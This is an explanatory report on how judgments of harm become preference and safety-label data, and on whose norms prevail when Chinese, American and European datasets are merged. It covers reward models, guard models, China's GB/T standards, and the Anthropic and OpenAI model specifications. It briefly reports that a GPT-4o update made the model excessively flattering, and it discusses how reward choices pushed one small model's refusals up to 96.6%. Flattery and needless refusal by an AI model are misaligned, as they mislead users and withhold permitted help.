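# Whose idea of harm results when preference datasets from different jurisdictions are merged

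## How judgments of harm become training data

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, in two broad phases. A model first learns to continue text, and at this stage it will continue almost anything. It then learns which answers people want and which it should withhold. For this second phase, developers need records in which people or other models have marked which answers are better and which are harmful. These judges follow written instructions that reflect the law, company policy and culture of the place where they were written, so a joke about a prophet may be marked acceptable in one country and harmful in another.

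A team may spend hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions, on these records, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human feedback. Many newcomers, it adds, use feedback from AI systems or ready-made models instead. Developers also borrow one another's datasets and combine them. China, the United States and the European Union have different rules on political speech, sexuality and religion, so a dataset that combines judgments from all three can contain opposite judgments of the same answer. A model trained on it still has to behave in some way, so the question is whose idea of harm it ends up with.

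### One prompt, two answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short comment arguing that the government was wrong to raise the retirement age. Answer A is the requested comment, which calls the decision a betrayal of working people. Answer B instead gives the arguments for and against without taking a side.

A preference dataset is a large collection of items, each containing a prompt, two or more answers, and a record of which answer an annotator judged better. The judgment is relative to the alternatives shown, so, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer may be wrong as long as the other one is worse. Annotators often record how strongly they feel on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually reduce this to a win or loss before training. The record is then the same whether an annotator slightly preferred one answer or found the other outrageous.

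A safety label records whether a prompt, an answer, or the two read together are harmful, often with a category of harm. A single label may combine several opinions. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected at least three annotations per sample, each chosen from 24 categories. They then merged 22 of the categories into "unsafe" and kept "safe" and "needs caution" as they were. The resulting three-way label no longer shows what kind of harm the annotators saw.

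The verdict depends heavily on the labelling guideline, the written instructions on what to count as harmful. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) told annotators for *BeaverTails*, a dataset from Peking University, that on political and other contested questions a neutral answer giving both sides is safe and a strong subjective opinion is unsafe. An annotator correctly following those instructions would most likely mark A unsafe and B safe, and would then have to rank B above A for harmlessness, because the same instructions place every safe answer above every unsafe one. An annotator correctly following a guideline that does not treat political opinion as a harm would mark both answers safe and prefer A because it does what the user asked.

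Changing the wording of a harm's definition can change the labels, much more for some harms than for others. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) had GPT-5.4 label the same 392 conversations, changing only the definition of each harm. Any two definitions of hate speech produced different labels in 3 to 20 cases per thousand, compared with 209 to 587 for non-violent crime. Hate speech has a fairly tight core, an attack on people for a protected characteristic, which most definitions capture in a sentence. Non-violent crime ranges from copyright infringement to drug manufacture, and a one-paragraph definition cannot cover which of these acts belong. The study did not test political speech, but it looks more like non-violent crime than hate speech in this respect.

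Longer guidelines make annotators more consistent, up to a point. Three people who read Berlin and Swanda's full rulebook for non-violent crime, which was much longer than a paragraph, failed to agree unanimously on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three models that read the same document. This gain in consistency also gives more power to whoever writes the rulebook, because annotators have less room to depart from it.

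Outsiders seldom see these documents. Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* that the buyer of the data and the firm that supplies the annotators agree on them in private. OpenAI published the instructions for its early model InstructGPT in 2022 and later deleted them.

### From the label to the model's behaviour

No annotator can sit beside a model while it trains on many thousands of prompts. Developers therefore train a stand-in, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Usually it is itself a language model with a small extra layer that produces the score. It learns from the preference records through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952. In words: the chance that an annotator prefers B to A depends only on how far B's score exceeds A's. In symbols, with r for the score:

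P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

When answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that B is preferred is one half. When B's score is two points higher, the probability is 0.88. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing because, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2*, the probability depends only on the difference between them. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and in particular it does not mark an answer as safe.

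For each pair, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when B is two points ahead, and 2.13 when A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty over the whole dataset, so this record pushes B's score up and A's down. It also shifts the scores of similar answers, so judgments about pensions can change the scores of answers about taxes or strikes that no annotator read. If another record in the dataset prefers A to B, the model still gives each answer only one score.

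Many factors affect that one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and even the layout of the labelling screen. Someone who sees only A's low score cannot tell whether A lost because of its politics or its writing.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each round of training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually aims to raise the average score while keeping the model close to what it was before this stage. Without that limit, the model can learn to produce text that scores highly but that people don't like.

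*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version in detail. The Chinese model wrote sixteen answers to each question. The procedure subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score and divided the result by the spread of the group's scores. It then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. If eight of the sixteen answers to the pension prompt argue the case, eight stay neutral, and the reward model scores neutrality higher, every neutral answer becomes more likely and every partisan one less likely. After enough rounds the model stops writing the comment, although nobody gave it a rule about pensions.

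DeepSeek-R1's training pipeline also combined preference records with safety labels. For helpfulness, another DeepSeek model judged pairs of answers, four times per pair with the order shuffled, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. For safety, they used 106,000 prompts with answers marked "safe" or "unsafe" under predefined guidelines, and trained a second reward model to tell the two apart. Each general prompt belonged to only one of the datasets, and answers to it received only that dataset's reward. Answer A's reward would therefore depend heavily on which dataset its prompt was in. It would probably score well on a helpfulness prompt because it follows the request, but its score on a safety prompt would depend on what the guidelines say about criticising a government.

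### Guard models

A guard model is a classifier that reads a prompt or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe, often with a category. That label can be interpreted by itself, whereas a reward model's score is meaningful only when compared with another score. Companies use guard models to block unsafe requests and outputs while a chatbot is running, and to label training data.

The definition of harm is easier to see in a guard model, because someone has to write down the categories. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists nine, including violence, sexual content and "politically sensitive topics". It defines the last as the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, where this could deceive the public or cause social harm. On Alibaba's own test of Chinese political prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard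 model scored 88.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 18.9. It scored 65.6 on a Chinese translation of a general safety test, so difficulty with Chinese cannot explain most of the gap. Alibaba produced both the political labels and the higher-scoring guard, and the most likely explanation is that Meta's guard had learned a different idea of harm.

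A guard can also replace the reward model. In one experiment, the Qwen Team gave a small model a reward of 1 when the guard classified both its reasoning and answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team added a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, refusals fell to 5.3%, while an independent guard still rated 98.1% of the answers safe. So a category list written for a filter can shape a model's own behavior, and how much the model refuses depends on what else the developers reward.

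### What makes a dataset Chinese, American or European

People call safety data Chinese or American without distinguishing three possible meanings. The country's law may have dictated what annotators had to mark. A company based there may have written the policy, perhaps going well beyond what the law requires. Or the annotators may live there and have applied their own sense of what is offensive.

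A single dataset can draw its annotators, prompts and harm categories from different countries. The annotators of BeaverTails were 70 crowdworkers whose pay Ji and colleagues compare with Beijing's minimum wage, but many of the prompts came from the American company Anthropic, and the harm categories drew on earlier research that included Anthropic's. A university project wrote the guideline, which called for the same neutrality about the US president as about the Chinese government. The dataset is Chinese if classified by its annotators, but largely not if classified by its prompts.

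Labels produced by a model are even harder to tie to a jurisdiction, because they reflect the judgments of the people who trained the model. Alibaba used several of its own Qwen models to produce the preliminary labels for Qwen3Guard's training data, so a developer in any country who uses Qwen3Guard to label a new dataset also applies Alibaba's policy.

### Ways of merging

The simplest merge combines the sources unchanged. A source means a dataset together with the rules and annotators behind it. If one source's annotators prefer B and another's prefer A, the merged dataset keeps both records, and the reward model fits them as closely as it can. Nobody has to compare the two guidelines or even know that they conflict.

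Another approach translates every source's labels into one taxonomy, a shared list of harm categories. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) found at least ten schemes with no exact equivalence among the resources it audited. The industry consortium MLCommons has proposed a common list, but many organisations still use their own, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic models. Onuoha and colleagues call mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement". They mapped each label by its definition, not its name, recorded it under two categories if it straddled them, and set aside labels that did not fit. They also kept the original labels so that a reader who disagrees can redo the mapping. Their six categories include hate speech and misinformation but not political opinion as such. Under their rules, an "unsafe" mark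 given to answer A for its politics would be recorded as outside the framework. A less careful mapper might file it under misinformation, and the reason for the mark would be lost. In either case, mapping changes the name of the harm but does not change the original verdict of safe or unsafe.

Relabelling goes further and replaces the verdicts. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, drew 32,460 samples from nine datasets and first worked out a shared list of 15 harms. They judged that carrying over the old labels would bring in "mismatch and noise", so they relabelled every sample. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each classified all the samples, and their label was accepted for the 20,133 where all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories. Human adjudicators decided the other 12,327, or 38%, using the new definitions. Mo and colleagues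 chose models from three developers to offset the biases of any one provider. But all three providers are American, and a view they share would count as agreement and become the label.

The last method keeps the sources apart during training. Each record carries a mark for its source, and the reward model or the language model learns to take the mark into account. Answer A can then score low under one mark and high under another, and whoever sets the mark when the model is in use chooses between the two verdicts. Keeping the original labels on record does not achieve this by itself. Onuoha and colleagues preserve them for human readers, but a model trained only on the mapped labels would not learn from them.

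A merge settles a conflict when somebody notices that two sources disagree, makes a choice, and records it where others can contest it. Berlin and Swanda describe a small case from Cisco, where a public description, a reviewers' workbook and a classification prompt differed on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment. The team debated the contradiction and recorded a ruling for every later document to follow. A merge conceals a conflict when it produces a verdict on answer A that nobody chose. The same method can do either. Relabelling settles the conflict if the guideline includes a rule on political opinion, whether or not one likes the rule, but otherwise leaves the decision to the annotators' habits. Anyone assessing a merge of Chinese, American and European labels therefore has to find out whether somebody decided about answer A, and who it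 was.

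## China: a national standard that tells annotators what to mark

China has a national standard on what annotators should mark as harmful. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), or GB/T 45654, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, sets rules for the people who label them, and gives the scores a finished model should reach. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a full English translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University.

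State bodies, companies and universities wrote the standard together, including a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. It mainly concerns services offered to the public that can shape opinion or mobilise people, and one of its stated purposes is to support their registration and testing. It cites the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a regulation that seven government bodies issued in July 2023.

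### The 31 risks

Appendix A sorts the risks into five groups. Appendix B gives the minimum number of blocked keywords and test questions that a provider should prepare for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk | Must-refuse questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
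| Commercial violations | 5 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |
| Unreliable content in sensitive services | 2 | no minimum | 20 | no minimum |

The first group begins with three political risks: inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security or harming the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining social stability. It then lists terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false and harmful information, and anything else that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The second group covers discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation and health, and includes a category for other kinds.

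The commercial risks include infringing intellectual property and leaking trade secrets. The risks to personal rights include damage to someone's health, reputation or privacy. The last two safety risks are grossly inaccurate content and content that is merely useless to the user, and they apply to services such as medical advice and finance.

An American or European developer would recognise most of this list. CSET's (2025) survey of Chinese standards made the same point about the document's February 2024 predecessor. Bias, privacy and copyright are widely recognised risks, while guidance on answering questions about China's political system and history is specific to the country's tightly censored internet. The minimums in the table are higher for the first two groups. A provider should have at least 200 keywords for harm to the national image, but needs none for trade secrets.

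The appendix names the risks without defining them. "Harming the national image" could cover an invented massacre or an accurate report about polluted rivers. Berlin and Swanda's experiment with definitions suggests that labels for a category this broad will depend heavily on the fuller instructions, which each provider writes. Appendix B calls for providers to draw up their own procedures and criteria for recognising all 31 risks, so they decide most of what each risk covers.

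### How a safety label is made

The standard distinguishes functional annotation, which teaches a model to carry out tasks, from safety annotation, which makes its answers safer. A provider must write separate rules for each and train annotators in the relevant laws, the labelling rules and the methods for checking labels. It must then test annotators on their legal knowledge and ability to spot risks, and only those who pass may work. The provider must repeat both the training and the test periodically.

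One person labels an item and a different person reviews it. Reviewers check only a sample of each batch of functional data, but at least one auditor must approve every item of safety data. Annotators therefore have little room to apply their own sense of what is offensive.

A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674, deals directly with preference data. Its definition of preference annotation allows for bad examples as well as good ones, so that the model learns to give fewer answers like the bad ones. CSET, which published a translation of an earlier draft as *Cybersecurity Technology*, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and content that portrays China unflatteringly.

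When annotators disagree, an arbitrator makes the final decision and records it. If the arbitrator cannot approve a label, the team discards the item or labels it again. The resulting dataset contains one label per item, and an outsider who cannot see the arbitrator's records has no way to contest the decision.

The companion recommends at least 200 safety items for each risk, or 6,200 for the full list, and says safety items should make up at least 3% of all labelled data. If more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail the check, the provider must discard the batch.

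The companion also includes model answers, such as a pair responding to a user who asks how to download pirated software. The preferred answer declines, explains that this is illegal under China's Copyright Law, and suggests buying the program or finding a free, legal alternative. The rejected answer points out that piracy saves money, warns about viruses and offers download addresses. American annotators would probably rank the two the same way, but a developer who put this pair into a global dataset would also be training the model to cite Chinese copyright law to American users.

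In another example, the user asks how to build a perpetual-motion machine. The preferred answer explains that such a machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, and the rejected one gives design steps. The companion classes the rejected answer as a safety risk because it contradicts basic science. A developer elsewhere might well record the same mistake as poor quality rather than harm, so two datasets could rank the answers the same way but differ on whether the rejected one is labeled unsafe.

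### Questions the model must refuse and questions it must answer

Providers test the finished model with three banks of questions. The first contains at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them for human grading and at least 1,000 for automatic grading. In each sample, at least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The standard applies this threshold to the model's raw output, before any filtering. To meet it, a provider therefore has to change the model itself, not just block keywords in the chat window. Safety labels are one of the main tools for making that change.

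The second bank contains at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, covering the 17 risks in the first two groups. Testers draw at least 300, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. The third bank contains at least 500 questions that the model must not refuse. Testers again draw at least 300, and the model should refuse no more than 5% of them.

This third bank covers China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs (people the state honours for dying for the country). It also covers gender, age, occupation and health. Each subject needs at least 20 questions. The main text of the standard likewise requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

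Because of the must-answer questions, a cautious developer can't pass by training its model to avoid Chinese politics altogether. The model has to answer many questions about the political system or the martyrs, and its answers must not harm the national image or fall under any other listed risk. The refusal test checks only whether the model answered, while the 90% test checks what it said. To pass both, the developer needs examples of acceptable answers as well as refusals. The companion therefore requires labelling rules that show annotators how to write "positive, guiding" responses to risky prompts.

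Someone who wants to remove Chinese political rules from a merged dataset might start by searching for refusals. That search would miss the acceptable answers, which teach the model a particular account of Chinese history just as effectively.

The provider of a specialised model, such as a tax assistant, may leave out must-answer subjects that the service does not cover, but it must then include them among the questions to refuse. One Chinese model may therefore have to answer a question about a historical figure that another must refuse.

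The rules can also change quickly. Appendix B calls for providers to update the keywords at least weekly and the question banks at least monthly, and the standard requires staff who keep up with national policy. A dataset that a foreign developer downloaded two years ago may reflect a policy that Chinese providers no longer apply.

### What the standard requires when sources are combined

The standard treats an open-source dataset as a data source, like a website or a commercial supplier. Before collecting from a source, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The phrase refers mainly to the 29 risks in the first four groups. After collection, the provider repeats the check and then filters all the data it plans to use.

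Foreign data must be "reasonably combined" with domestic data. CSET's translators note that the Chinese word for "foreign" here includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. GB/T 45654 gives no ratio. A third standard, GB/T 45652, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), doesn't give one either. It adds only that the domestic data must be in the same training batch as the foreign data.

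GB/T 45652 requires each source to supply at least 1% of the data of its type, and text in one language counts as a type. If a provider has a million English records, every English source must contribute at least 10,000, so a smaller foreign dataset would not qualify. Each sample must also be labelled with the dataset and organisation it came from. For fine-tuning data that an AI service generated, the provider must record the service's developer and version. A merged dataset that follows these rules keeps the information a developer would need to train on the sources separately.

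Suppose a Chinese provider wants to add an American safety dataset with 10,000 preference pairs, and samples 1,000 of them. In 600, the preferred answer is a harmless refusal and the rejected one is plainly harmful, such as instructions for fraud. In another 30, the preferred answer contains a listed risk. One such answer might be an essay in favour of Taiwan's independence. The American annotators chose it because it was well written, but a Chinese reviewer would very likely mark it as separatism.

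If the reviewers count a pair as bad when any part of it is bad, 630 of the 1,000 pairs (63%) fail, and the provider may not use the dataset. If they count only the preferred answers, 30 (3%) fail, so the dataset passes and the provider then filters out the offending essays, probably about 300 in the full set. If the sample had 60 of these essays instead of 30, 6% would fail and the provider would lose all 10,000 pairs, including the thousands about fraud on which annotators in both countries agree.

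The provider could also keep each essay but mark it as rejected and add a refusal as the preferred answer. The American dataset would then contribute its prompts and texts to the merge but not its preference labels.

The 5% rule catches foreign labels that are more permissive than the Chinese list, because they let prohibited content through, but it does not catch stricter ones. If the American guideline told annotators to reject any direct legal advice, the preferred answers would contain nothing illegal, and the American rule would enter the Chinese dataset without anyone having considered it.

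### Examples that are harmful on purpose

It remains unclear which way of counting is correct, because the three standards are inconsistent. GB/T 45674 bans listed risks only from the preferred answer, and its piracy example includes a harmful rejected answer. GB/T 45654 makes no exception for rejected answers. It applies the 5% limit to every source and requires providers to remove illegal and unhealthy information from all training data. GB/T 45652 applies the same limit to fine-tuning data and requires that the data contain no known safety risks after filtering. Taken literally, GB/T 45654 and GB/T 45652 would both forbid the rejected answer that GB/T 45674 gives as an example.

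The drafters probably wanted outside data to be clean, while allowing trained annotators to write harmful examples under supervision. GB/T 45654 recommends storing safety data separately, which fits this interpretation. But an open-source preference dataset is both outside data and safety data. The texts do not specify which rule applies to it, so each provider has to choose or ask the authorities.

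### CHILLGuard: a guard model built on the list

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model for Chinese text built by researchers at Tsinghua University and several other institutions. The model's 31 categories match Appendix A and are based on the Civil Code, the Interim Measures and an earlier regulation on online content.

Their training set of 405,007 samples is itself merged from several sources. More than half, 213,315 samples, comes from the Chinese part of PolyGuard, a multilingual safety dataset. The team also collected posts from Quora, X and Weibo and had an uncensored model turn them into prompts. They also took prompts from real users of Chinese services and had a model rewrite them with homophones, historical allusions and irony, which people use to get past censors. The team had harmless prompts rewritten too, with instructions to keep the results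 in line with Chinese law and ethics.

More than five specialists in security, linguistics and law wrote an annotation standard for the real prompts, but the team relied on models for the final labels. Four models from Chinese organisations, including Alibaba's Qwen3, voted on whether a sample was safe. A DeepSeek model broke ties and alone decided which of the 31 categories an unsafe sample belonged to. Yu and colleagues say the data from PolyGuard was relabelled too. The breakdown of the dataset gives only the final counts, not the number of labels that changed, which would have helped measure how far the two ideas of harm differ. CHILLGuard's categories therefore come from the state, but its individual labels reflect how a handful of Chinese developers had already trained their models.

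Unsafe samples make up 32.57% of the training set, more than six times the 5% limit, because a guard model needs examples of harmful text to learn to recognise it. A Chinese provider that wanted to train a chatbot on this dataset would first have to decide how to count the unsafe samples towards the limit.

On the team's own test of 51,745 samples, the largest CHILLGuard model had an F1 score of 89.77, compared with 77.44 for Qwen3Guard on its stricter setting and 50.69 for Meta's Llama Guard 4.

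| Category | CHILLGuard (largest) | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma-9B (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism and extremism | 91.38 | 57.66 | 55.22 |
| Separatism, national unity and social stability | 88.55 | 30.08 | 2.91 |
| National security and national image | 88.90 | 20.25 | 6.91 |
| Subversion of state power | 90.00 | 20.56 | 1.12 |

The American guard models find a fair amount of the terrorist content but miss most of what is labeled subversion in the Chinese data. Alibaba's test of Chinese political prompts showed a similar gap.

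CHILLGuard's lead is less impressive than it looks, because Chinese models labelled the test and CHILLGuard was trained on labels made in the same way. Its score therefore partly measures agreement with the models that labelled its training data. On three outside tests of model answers, Meta's older Llama Guard 3 averaged 83.27 and the largest CHILLGuard model averaged 79.16.

### What is binding and what is known about enforcement

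GB/T marks a recommended national standard, and a catalogue entry classifies GB/T 45674, *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), as one. In the texts, clauses that use the Chinese word for "shall" require providers to train and examine annotators, have an auditor approve every safety label, stay within the 5% limit, combine foreign with domestic data, and reach the 90% mark. Clauses that use the word for "should" recommend that providers cover all 31 risks in their labelling rules and store safety data separately, and both are optional under the assessment method.

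Both appendices, which contain the list of risks, the sizes of the question banks, and the 95% and 5% refusal-rate thresholds, are for reference only. The companion standard, GB/T 45674, requires safety data to cover the main risks in Appendix A, but only recommends the figure of 200 items per risk. A provider could therefore comply with GB/T 45654 while leaving some risks out of its labelling rules, then fail to comply with GB/T 45674 because its data do not cover those risks.

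A recommended standard can still have practical force when officials use it to register and test services, but how much force this one has is uncertain. In December 2025, CSET doubted that Chinese companies would follow the standards closely in their rush to release new models. In its 2026 translation, CSET found it unclear whether anyone could enforce the more stringent measures, given the fierce competition and how quickly companies replace their models.

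Publication has also been slow. The authorities issued GB/T 45654 in April 2025 and put it online at the end of June. By 19 December 2025, almost seven weeks after GB/T 45674 took effect, CSET had not found a public copy of its full text. Outsiders could then look up the 31 risks, but not the final rules for ranking one answer above another.

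## The United States and the European Union: companies write the labels within legal limits

Neither the United States nor the European Union has an equivalent of China's list of 31 risks. No public authority in either place tells annotators which chatbot answers to mark as harmful, so developers make most labelling decisions themselves. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, observe that most training methods steer models towards policies the company wrote or towards the preferences of individual users. Developers often choose those policies out of public view and with little public input. The law limits what a company may offer, and a few provisions apply to training.

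### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the American company Anthropic built the dataset now called HH-RLHF. The researchers wanted to test a training technique, not to define harm, so they left the company's share of that decision to crowdworkers, mostly letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmful" as they saw fit.

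The workers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

Bai and colleagues recruited most of their workers in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They also tried workers from other countries, but judged from spot checks that the quality was lower, without studying this systematically. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep based on how sophisticated and varied the workers' conversations were, without checking whether the workers agreed with anyone about harm. On about 320 comparisons, the workers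 and Anthropic's researchers agreed roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. That sample came from the combined data, so the figure does not isolate disagreement about harm.

HH-RLHF is American because its annotators lived in the United States, but 20 prolific crowdworkers are a poor sample of American opinion. A developer who finds a surprising label also cannot look up the rule behind it.

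Given the comment attacking the higher retirement age (answer A) and the neutral summary (answer B), a worker on the helpfulness task would probably choose A, because the user asked for it. A worker on the harmlessness task might see no harm in either and pick the weakest preference on the scale. Bai and colleagues dropped all such comparisons, so the harmlessness half of the dataset would contain no record that an American had judged a political opinion harmless. If a developer merged only that half with a Chinese dataset in which A is the rejected answer, the merged data would contain only the Chinese judgment of this pair.

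Using both the helpfulness and harmlessness data restores the American judgments of harm, but the two sets conflict. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other. Models trained on a mixture could learn to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones.

### Published documents as labelling guidelines

Anthropic soon had a model, instead of people, judge harm. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), the model judged harmlessness by applying written principles, and human feedback covered only helpfulness. According to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*, the company's 2023 principles drew on sources including Apple's terms of service and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments negotiated in 1948.

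In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long constitution that explains its reasons and contains few fixed rules. Its model, Claude, is now the annotator and uses the constitution as a labelling guideline. *Claude's new constitution* reports that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to consider how likely, severe, reversible and widespread a harm would be, whether the information is freely available anyway, and whether the person at risk consented. Claude must weigh these factors against education, creativity, privacy, political freedom, the rule of law and other values, listed in no particular order. The document also counts legal, political, financial and reputational harm to Anthropic that arises because it was Claude that acted. Some answers may therefore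 be ranked lower because they would embarrass the company, and the preference record would not distinguish them from answers that endanger someone.

Claude would most likely rank the pension comment above the neutral summary under this document. Askell and colleagues treat a persuasive essay written on request as a performance rather than a sincere statement, so it does not break their honesty rules, although Claude may add a caveat. They also want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, so the neutral answer would probably rank higher if the user had only asked what to make of the reform. The BeaverTails guideline, by contrast, classifies a strong political opinion as unsafe in itself.

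OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, is closer to a rulebook. OpenAI planned to use the first draft as guidelines for researchers and for the "AI trainers" who supply human feedback, according to its *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a document written mainly for human readers. Any employee can propose changes, and staff from research, product, legal, policy, communications and other departments contribute. The Model Spec does not include every internal policy distinction, so OpenAI's annotators may work from more detailed instructions than the public can read.

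In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules in a conversation. These rules forbid sexual content involving minors, hateful content aimed at protected groups, praise for violent extremism, and political persuasion tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI can vary "system" rules, such as the one on erotica, between products or according to a user's age. Users and developers can change most of the rest.

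The rule on political persuasion depends on the audience. In OpenAI's examples, the model may write a speech arguing that a candidate is the best choice, but not social media posts that stir up anti-government sentiment among young people in Great Britain by stressing their economic anxieties. The pension comment is therefore acceptable if it addresses the general public. If the user asked for a version that plays on the fears of workers over 60, the model should decline and could offer an untargeted comment instead.

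The two comments might differ by only a few words, and an annotator who saw the text without the prompt might not notice that one of them was targeted. A Chinese reviewer could also reject the British-style posts, but on the grounds that they undermine social stability, regardless of the audience. If a developer filed both labels under "political content", the merged dataset would appear to show agreement. The difference would be visible only for an untargeted attack on the government, which OpenAI's rule allows and the Chinese reviewer might still reject.

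OpenAI's models should also follow the law of the place where the company deploys them. Whenever they leave out information for that reason, they must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it, and they must identify anything they add for legal reasons. Suppose a developer used a Chinese dataset's answers on political history to train a model that was meant to follow the Model Spec. An answer that left out a forbidden event without saying so would break OpenAI's rule, even in a country whose law required the omission.

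A label applied "under OpenAI's policy" is hard to interpret without a date, because OpenAI keeps revising its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a February 2025 revision that reinforced the company's commitment to intellectual freedom. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four more updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant refuses sexualised or violent immersive roleplay. The same answer could therefore deserve different labels depending on the user's age, which few preference records include.

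### Rules for customers and rules for models

Companies also publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a model. Dataset builders can easily mistake these policies for labelling guidelines because they list harms in convenient categories. The policies also partly reflect national law. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) found that companies tailor them to the jurisdictions where they operate.

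According to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying, but its model may write a speech for a candidate. A user who then campaigns with the speech risks losing their account, even though the Model Spec allowed the model to write it. A developer who took harm categories from the usage policies would label the speech unsafe, while one who used the Model Spec would label it safe, and both could truthfully say their labels follow OpenAI's policy.

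Anthropic relaxed its usage policy in 2025, replacing blanket prohibitions on political content with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. The change followed users' complaints that the old rules hindered legitimate research and writing, not a change in law. A dataset based on the earlier policy would make American norms look stricter on politics than the company now thinks they should be.

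Even a precise specification does not guarantee that labels or behaviour will match it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, contrary to the company's specification. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the specification, teach something inconsistent with it, or generalise in unintended ways. Developers who collect a model's answers as training data therefore copy its mistakes along with its policy, and they cannot tell which answers are mistakes just by reading the Model Spec.

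### What American law adds

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents Congress and the states from banning an opinion because of its content, with narrow exceptions such as incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, defamation and obscenity. A rule like China's on "harming the national image" would almost certainly be unconstitutional. But the amendment does not bind private companies, so a developer may still tell annotators to reject every political opinion. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as expression.

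The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined to accept at that early stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. If courts eventually rule that such output is not protected speech, states would have more freedom to regulate chatbots' answers directly.

The federal government has more influence as a customer. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" calls for historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can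 readily see them. The order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma.

The pension comment would pass, because the user asked for it. A labelling guideline would fail if it told annotators to prefer left-wing or right-wing answers when the question was neutral. A preference that came from 20 like-minded crowdworkers is harder to classify, since nobody intended it. The order gives no test for separating a safety rule from an ideological one, so a developer with a broad definition of hate speech cannot be sure which kind of rule it has written.

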